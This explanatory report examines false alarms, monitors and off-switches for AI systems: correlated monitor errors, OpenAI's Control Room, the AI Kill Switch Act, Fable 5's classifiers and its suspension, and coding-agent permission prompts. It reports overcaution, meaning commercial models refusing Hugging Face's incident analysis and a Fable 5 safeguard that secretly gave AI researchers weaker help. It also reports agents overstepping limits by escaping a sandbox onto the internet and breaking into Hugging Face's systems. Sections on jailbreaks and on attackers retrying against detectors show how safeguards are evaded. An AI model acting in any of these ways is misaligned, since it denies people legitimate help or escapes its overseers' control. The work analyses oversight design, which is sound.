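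Three leading models from different companies had a much higher correlation, 0.56, and made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Each model was right about 92 per cent of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, but it was right only 93 per cent of the time. Judging answers isn't the same task as detecting danger, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a designer who applied the formulas for independent errors to these judges would have expected less than a third of the errors the vote made.

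Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also found high correlations among accurate models, but hardly any difference between judges from one company and judges from several. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and smaller open ones, at 0.07. But a mixed group of eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models, because the smaller ones made many more mistakes.

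A monitor can also largely duplicate the model's own refusals. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors flagged requests the model refused more often than requests it answered. Suppose that a model refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests and a monitor flags 80 of the same 100. If their errors were independent, four requests would get past both. If the monitor instead flags 75 of the refused requests but only 5 of the 20 that the model answers, 15 get past both. The monitor's overall detection rate is 80 per cent in both cases, so it should be judged on the requests the model would otherwise answer.

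### Attackers and catastrophic losses

All of these formulas treat errors as random, but an attacker can look for inputs that cause them. Even an attacker who retries at random will probably get past a detector that catches 95 per cent of attempts within 14 attempts. The second reviewer lowered detection to 85.5 per cent, which gives the attacker a better than even chance of success within five. Banning accounts after a flag would make retrying harder, while an attacker who learned from each failure would need fewer attempts. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

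An attacker may also want false trips. Someone who can set off an interlock at will can shut down a service, as with hostile key pinning, or set it off repeatedly until operators disable the interlock. A low average false-trip rate on ordinary traffic does not prevent such attacks.

If the possible loss is catastrophic, the threshold C/L becomes very small, so a huge number of false trips may be justified. In the million-session example, if the loss were more than 2 million times the cost of a stop, even the sessions that the detector never flagged would be worth stopping, so the company shouldn't run the system at all until it has a better detector. Both C and L would be guesses in such a case, and a tenfold error in L changes the threshold tenfold.

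However, a larger potential loss doesn't make people any less likely to bypass the interlock. If a danger would cause a loss of L, the sensitive device that people bypass 20 per cent of the time leaves an expected loss of 0.208L, compared with about 0.06L for the less sensitive one, and this gap grows in proportion to L. Tolerating many false trips to prevent a catastrophe therefore makes sense only if the people affected by them can't easily bypass the interlock or have a good enough reason not to.

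## What off-switches do AI systems have, and what happens when the switch itself fails?

A guard switch can stop a power press by cutting one circuit, but a large AI model runs as many copies in data centres around the world. Engineers design the service so that no single failure stops it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough for this reason, and that a company may not control every data centre its model runs in. An off-switch has to cut off something that every copy needs, such as permission to produce output, passwords for other services, or access for users. This deliberately creates a single point of failure, so a fault there can also stop every copy.

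### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central off-switch for its research. Its *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. These jobs include tests, data processing and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task.

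A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in a job. Depending on the risk, they alert staff or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifying code to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
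4. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software rejects the request.

The third step causes the delay of up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. A job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and eventually wants jobs to stop immediately.

A stored permission resembles a certificate that lasts for seconds. Both let software accept a request without checking with the issuer each time, and both can remain usable after the issuer has withdrawn approval. But the 47-day maximum for website certificates is about 116,000 times as long as the stored permission's 35 seconds. Control Room also avoids the main weakness of certificate revocation, that notice of it may never reach the client, because a cancelled job stops when it can't get its next permission.

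The drawback is that every job depends on Control Room, which fails closed. If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, all the requests it covers fail until it is working again, according to 凤凰网. When Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for nearly two and a half hours in May 2026, existing websites were unaffected because their certificates were still valid. If Control Room were down for as long, jobs would probably stop within about 35 seconds and stay stopped for the rest of the outage.

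Such an outage would halt reinforcement learning, tests and data processing for all of OpenAI's most advanced research models at once, including unrelated experiments and safety tests. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, could probably continue because it doesn't need the model to generate output. ChatGPT's users should notice nothing, because OpenAI's public services are designed differently and have their own emergency procedures. The harm from a false trip would therefore be idle chips and lost research time, which makes failing closed much easier to justify than it would be for a service that hospitals or banks rely on.

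Repairs could become harder if engineers rely on the models that the outage has stopped. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it expected models to do most of its security work soon. If those were research models under Control Room, engineers would lose their help when they needed it, much as some of Microsoft's customers lost the admin centre during the Microsoft 365 outage. The engineers might still be able to use OpenAI's public models.

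Failing closed protects against a breakdown of Control Room but not of the monitoring. If the monitoring system never reports a dangerous job, Control Room will keep giving it permission. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job.

### An alert within minutes and a stop hours later

An incident on 20 September 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows how long the earlier stages can take. An AI agent in training reached the public internet from its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it offline, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The table shows the times Stan gives from OpenAI's incident report and the deadline that OpenAI's August rule for top-priority alerts would have set.

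| Minutes after the first successful question | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets through to the chatbot |
| 12 | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 15 | A staff member acknowledges it |
| 42 | Deadline for a pause, if the August rule applied |
| About 162 | Staff end the training run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, so this was a missed trip. Detection and acknowledgement took 15 of the 162 minutes. How much Control Room would have helped depends on what staff did during the remaining two hours and 27 minutes, which is unclear. If they immediately decided to stop the run but had trouble doing so, a 35-second switch could have ended it within 16 minutes of the first question. If they spent the time deciding, a faster switch would have saved very little time.

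OpenAI has since tried to remove the need for a decision in such cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new precautions on 18 November. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway.

This is a sensible response, but it relies on an automatic stop, which is what failed in September. A mechanism that rarely has to act can stay broken for months without anyone noticing, as the inspection device at Equifax did. The company therefore needs to test the stop regularly.

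### Thirty minutes to show that a flag is false

OpenAI had a rule against long deliberation before the September incident. The August post describes monitoring in several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token, a short piece of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

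OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something worrying. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets top priority and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes this as one 30-minute window, but OpenAI's post sets separate periods for the alert and the decision. If the teams used both in full, an hour could pass before anyone paused the job.

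Under this rule, a job should stop unless someone shows that it is safe to continue, whereas normally it might continue until someone showed that it was dangerous. If "conclusively" means that staff must be 99 per cent sure the flag is false, they would pause the job whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1 per cent. By the threshold rule C/L, that makes sense if a missed danger would do more than 100 times as much harm as a pause. OpenAI doesn't give a percentage, but its wording suggests that it considers a missed danger much worse than a false trip.

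Under this rule, the number of false trips also depends on how quickly staff can investigate. If the system raises 50 false top-priority flags a year and staff can clear 40 in time, the other 10 cause false trips. Better records might let them clear 45, which would halve the false trips without making the detector less sensitive. But the deadline may tempt people to dismiss a flag too readily. One of the teams that OpenAI pages is the research team, whose work a pause may interrupt, and the post doesn't specify who decides if the teams disagree.

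The rule doesn't require a pause during the investigation, so a dangerous job may continue for those 30 minutes. It also depends on people to pause the job. If the paging system fails or nobody answers, the job should stop because nobody has shown that the flag is false, but nobody is there to stop it. Without an automatic timer, a rule meant to fail closed would fail open. If the September alert had top priority, the run continued for about two hours after the deadline.

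Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would close the second gap. OpenAI also told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. This is encouraging, but a reconstruction of one known incident can't show how many false pages the same settings would produce in an ordinary month.

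OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model output it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between jobs. The company monitors only some of its work and, as The Next Web notes, did not disclose how much, so the estimate does not apply to its total computing. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring.

False trips may well waste less computing than the monitoring uses. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to a job's computing, the job would have to stand idle for one day for every five it ran before false trips wasted as much. This ignores research delays and staff time, but it suggests that wasted computing alone is a poor reason to make the rule more lenient.

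### Choosing how much to stop

When a stop affects only one person's work, pausing first and investigating afterwards is more practical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works alone for hours or days. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to a result the user wouldn't approve. If it detects a possible breach of a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

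If nobody answers an alert, the session presumably stays paused, so the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone responding in time. A false trip also wastes only some of one user's time, whereas pausing a large training run leaves many chips idle. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative, then adjusted it to interrupt people less. It tested its new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It published no rate of false trips, so outsiders can't tell how much the adjustments helped.

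Anthropic has also built monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. Axios reports that the company has concentrated more on testing whether monitors detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. In a test with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials, the monitors caught eight attacks in every trial and missed 20 in all of them, so even a perfect off-switch connected to those monitors would not have stopped those 20.

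Commercial off-switches let companies choose how much to stop. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch for businesses that run AI agents. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, the company's entire account. The switch then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the agent needs to work.

The threshold rule can help an operator choose between these options. Suppose that halting one agent costs $500 in lost work, halting the whole account costs $100,000, and the possible loss is $1 million in either case. Halting the suspicious agent is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.05 per cent. Halting the whole account as well is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger has spread to the other agents exceeds about 10 per cent. The narrow option lets an operator act on weak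 evidence, so an operator with only an account-wide switch would probably wait longer.

If several agents share a fault, stopping only some of them can leave part of the danger in place. After the September incident, OpenAI temporarily paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, rather than ending just one training run. The pause would have been excessive if the fault affected only one sandbox, but it was reasonable while the company didn't know whether others had it.

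Blocking credentials is a form of revocation, so it raises the question browser makers faced about what to do when a status server can't be reached. If another service can't check an agent's credential, failing open might let a halted agent continue, while failing closed would cut off healthy agents throughout the company. Axios doesn't report whether the product fails open or closed, or how quickly a stop takes effect. Both matter for a business whose agents handle payments or customer orders. Axios also mentions a more drastic proposal to apply the same idea to hardware, with chips that need a valid licence to run.

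### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill in the US Congress would require off-switches and let the government order their use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It had not become law by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

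As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output;
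- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Loss of control includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could cover a trivial mistake. The main protection against an excessive response is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

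The order could also come too late, because it requires an incident that has already happened. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach. That breach happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The government could argue that the exclusion ended once the models left the test environment, but the text doesn't settle the point. The sponsors also cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June over their hacking abilities, but the bill's list of incidents doesn't include an ability alone.

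In their announcement, the bill's sponsors promise a framework that runs from slowing a system down to shutting it off, but under the bill the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring one. Possible measures include limiting the system's speed or computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If the final rules left out the backup, a hospital or power company that relied on the system might have nothing to switch to when an order came.

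A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an order. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would owe all of it after 25 days. But the bill excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might therefore discover during an emergency that its switch didn't work, and avoid a penalty by repairing it within that period.

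The bill doesn't require companies to test their switches regularly, or specify whether a broken switch should stop the system or let it run. European machinery law requires a machine to stop if a guard's interlock fails. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September that, Stan reports, directs state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

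How often the switch trips falsely will also depend on who controls it. Senator John Kennedy's rival proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies, but another senator blocked it in September. A company may wait too long to stop its own model because it loses revenue whenever it does. Officials don't lose that revenue and might expect more blame for a disaster than for an unnecessary stop, so they may act too soon.

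### How a mistaken order would end

A company that thought an order under the AI Kill Switch Act was mistaken would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, which is longer than the whole Microsoft 365 disruption lasted, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

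The bill provides no time limit for an order, no procedure for restoring service after a mistake, and no compensation for the company or for customers who relied on the system. The company would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable, but not necessarily before the system stopped.

After any order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. The sponsors want to preserve records so that people can learn from failures, but keeping the weights would also make it easier to recover from a mistaken shutdown. Once the Secretary or a court lifted the order, the company could restart the model without repeating the training.

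## Have false alarms already changed AI safeguards?

False alarms have already changed AI safeguards, though they haven't always weakened them. Between June and August 2026, Anthropic made one filter on its Claude Fable 5 model stricter and another more lenient. Meanwhile, programmers were approving almost every safety prompt from their coding agents, and a company under attack turned to a Chinese model because American models refused to help.

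### Fable 5 launched with deliberate false trips

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

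Anthropic warned at launch that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most questions about biology and chemistry, even harmless ones, fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough.

A classifier that tried to block only dangerous requests would let some through, because it misjudges borderline cases. Anthropic therefore also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, because a minor jailbreak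 may only unlock requests that were harmless anyway.

Some users are affected far more than the average, as with Anthropic's earlier classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model fell back in about 8 per cent of the tasks in one general index and about 35 per cent in a test of long, complex jobs. Another group of testers found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain more science than ordinary conversations do, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's figure.

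The effect of a false trip by the classifier also depended on how people reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, users got an answer from Opus 4.8, which was only slightly weaker on the general index. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on fallback. On a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 93 per cent with fallback and 56 per cent when the testers counted refusals as failures.

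One of Fable 5's safeguards made the model give less effective help when it detected certain requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reason for making the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, whereas Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and have "very few false positives".

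The apology is therefore poor evidence that false alarms weaken safeguards. The outcry was about concealment, and the visible replacement may well catch more harmless requests than the hidden version did. Visibility still matters to users, because someone who doesn't know a safeguard has tripped can't report the mistake and may act on a bad answer.

### An order about foreigners cut off everyone

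Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the flaw on 11 June. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and then sent the order.

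The order covered foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the order came at about 5.30 p.m. and that customers lost access at about 10 p.m. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so most of the people newly excluded by the order were citizens of friendly countries.

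A company can shut off service selectively only if it can tell its users apart. If it is ordered to stop serving foreign users and can't identify them, it has to stop serving American ones too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. Such controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but they would reduce users' privacy, and nationality is a crude guide to who is likely to attack a computer system.

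Stopping only the dangerous ability might have been better. Fable 5 already sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could perhaps have done the same with nearly all security-related programming questions while it trained a better classifier. But the government might not have trusted another classifier so soon after Amazon got past the existing ones.

The government also may not have wanted a narrower stop. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising that the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

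### Was the alarm warranted?

White House adviser David Sacks made the administration's case publicly. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the government acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but Sacks replied in a post that this was "not what the trusted partner and the USG [US government] believe" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026).

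Officials also argued that other models on the market were less of a risk because none was as capable as Mythos. Other reported motives had weaker support. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Tom's Hardware reported a senator's claim that Mythos had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours during a test. *The Once and Future Fable* attributes that claim to a series of misunderstandings, but accepts that Mythos was a great help to the testers.

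Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It later tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that all of them could match the most serious result in Amazon's report.

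Many outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led an open letter that had over 40 signatures within two days. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". According to SC Media, the letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that some of the signatories had themselves warned about Mythos in April.

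Amazon's researchers had found a real gap in the safeguards, so the alarm had some basis. But the order was meant to keep a dangerous ability from people who might misuse it, and it prevented very little if anyone could get the same results from models that stayed online. On the published evidence, it looks like a false trip. But that evidence comes mainly from Anthropic and people who wanted the models back, and the government has not published the tests that one official said it ran. On 12 June the government also couldn't rule out that a small gap would lead to a larger one in the safeguards around a much more capable model.

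The jailbreak was an even weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The model already lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, so the discovery did not change what the model's vetted users could do. The government may have been more worried about who those users were. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

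### Nobody had agreed how the stop would end

Unlike the owner of an expired certificate, who knows that a valid replacement will restore service, Anthropic had no equally clear test to pass. Its staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible at present.

Anthropic then made changes to satisfy the government, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged them inadequate, a US official told Axios. After further fixes, agency heads gradually gave their approval. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government agreed on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

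If both sides had agreed in advance which tests a repaired model must pass, and who would run them, Anthropic could have started on the right repair at once. The company has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
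- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first point, according to Anthropic's tests. A shared scale might have exposed the disagreement sooner, but the proposal doesn't set a score at which a model should go offline or come back, so two organisations could agree that a jailbreak scores six out of ten and still disagree about whether to take the model offline.

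### Stricter on hacking, more lenient on biology

Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. In over 99 per cent of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon reported, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. So a stop that many experts considered a false alarm led to more false alarms for programmers. At Guam, by contrast, staff responded to nuisance alerts by switching off most of the warning system. The outcomes probably differed because the people annoyed by Fable 5's false trips had no control over the classifier, while the government, which had some influence, was worried that it would miss harmful requests.

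In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Requests about fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, because the answers could be used for either medicine or weapons.

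Anthropic made the change partly because of complaints and partly because it had promised at launch to reduce false positives. Its engineers rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained it. They then checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

The 85 per cent figure alone can't show whether the classifier became more accurate or just less strict. Suppose that 100,000 biology requests include 20 dangerous ones. The old classifier sends 50,000 requests to the weaker model and catches 19 of the 20. The new one sends only 7,500. If it still catches 19, it has become better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. If it catches only 15, it misses five dangerous requests instead of one, so protection has weakened even though users would notice the same 85 per cent improvement.

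In the second case, 4 of the 42,500 requests that no longer fall back are dangerous, or about 1 in 10,600. By the threshold rule, the change is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous request does less than about 10,600 times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback. The change might be acceptable for many kinds of misuse, but hardly for help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic gives no missed-detection rate for either version. To settle the question, it would have to test both classifiers on the same dangerous requests, which neither had seen in training, and publish the share that each one missed. It should report disguised requests separately, because the company warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Outside experts should decide which requests count as dangerous. Otherwise, a miss could be counted as a correct answer just because the rewritten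 rules now permit its topic.

The tests would also have to be large. If a classifier missed none of 300 dangerous requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

False alarms probably fell mainly because the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The first version blocked almost everything to do with biology, so Anthropic could remove many false alarms by allowing requests that were far from dangerous. Some loss of protection is still plausible. In June, Anthropic justified its large safety margin for cybersecurity by saying the classifier would miss fewer harmful requests. By the same reasoning, a classifier with a smaller margin in biology should miss more, unless its accuracy has improved enough to compensate.

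Anthropic has since given Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, because Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Verified life-science organisations can apply for fewer restrictions. The page also implies that cybersecurity filters still had a higher false-positive rate than the other filters in September.

### Coding agents and the approve button

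Users can't adjust Fable 5's classifiers, but they can approve a permission prompt without checking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally requested permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Each prompt was a small interlock, since the agent had to wait for approval.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that within weeks users paid less attention to approval prompts, and that they accepted about 93 per cent of them. By August 2026 they were accepting 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

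A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful programmer will approve those 97. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do read some requests closely. But a plan may also give them more to object to than a single command does.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

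This is much better evidence of habituation than the approval rate, and more direct than the evidence from the Cape Town smoke alarms, because the researchers knew which prompts were dangerous. But it may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them, and people might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts, so it had a product to promote.

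Anthropic had already tried to reduce the number of permission prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a feature, introduced in October 2025, that runs the agent in a sandbox, where it can work freely in the project folder but can't reach the network by default. This removed the need for most prompts and cut their number by 84 per cent.

Auto mode goes further by letting a classifier decide what to approve instead of the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and did no worse in longer sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have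 been doing different work.

The experiment's figures can be put into the earlier formula for a device that people sometimes bypass. If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts and users miss 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands in the rest, protection fails about 90 per cent of the time. Auto mode, which misses 11 per cent, would do better even if people bypassed it in 88 per cent of sessions. The calculation combines real users' habits with testers' mistakes, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the gap is so wide that large errors in either would not change the conclusion.

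Anthropic published both error rates for auto mode, but not for the biology classifier. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage system like the company's filter for weapons information, with a first stage that leans towards blocking. The second stage cut false alarms on real traffic from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but it raised missed dangers from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

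There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every command carefully, but it is a large improvement for someone who had been skipping the prompts altogether.

The design also limits the disruption from each false alarm. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job and usually finds one. It goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

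### Hugging Face used a less guarded model

People can also get round a safeguard by choosing a product that doesn't have it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the team first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

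Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them, based on the company's later report, as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The refusals didn't hinder the attacker, and they were clear false trips because the people asking were investigating a crime against their own company.

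Switching models also let Hugging Face keep the evidence, including stolen passwords, on its own computers. It might have preferred its own machines for that reason even if the commercial models had answered its requests. The company advises others to have a capable model ready before an attack, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

Others drew a stronger conclusion. Sacks had defended the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June over a gap in its safeguards, but he now wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on freely downloadable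 models, so he benefits when people prefer them.

Sacks's argument holds for tasks that an unguarded model does equally well. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a harmful request that the safeguard misses does little extra damage, so under the threshold rule fewer false trips are acceptable. The argument doesn't hold for tasks that only the most advanced models can do, and GLM-5.2's success at reading logs doesn't show that it could match Mythos 5 at breaking into systems.

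### How far the evidence reaches

Real incidents have also led companies to tighten their safeguards. After the July break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and barred its researchers from using it. Hugging Face put stricter controls on its systems and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI tightened its rules again after an agent got online in September. Companies seem to respond to whichever kind of error has just hurt them, rather than steadily weakening their protections. As with the certificate outages, though, the record mainly contains changes that companies chose to announce.

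Nearly all of this evidence concerns filters and permission prompts, which may interrupt the same person dozens of times a day. The testers' attention faded over 50 prompts in one session. An emergency stop might happen once in several years, too rarely for anyone to get used to it like that, and a user can't dismiss it with a click. The risk is more likely to come from the few people who control the stop, and the experiments with programmers are little help in predicting how those people would behave after a damaging mistake.

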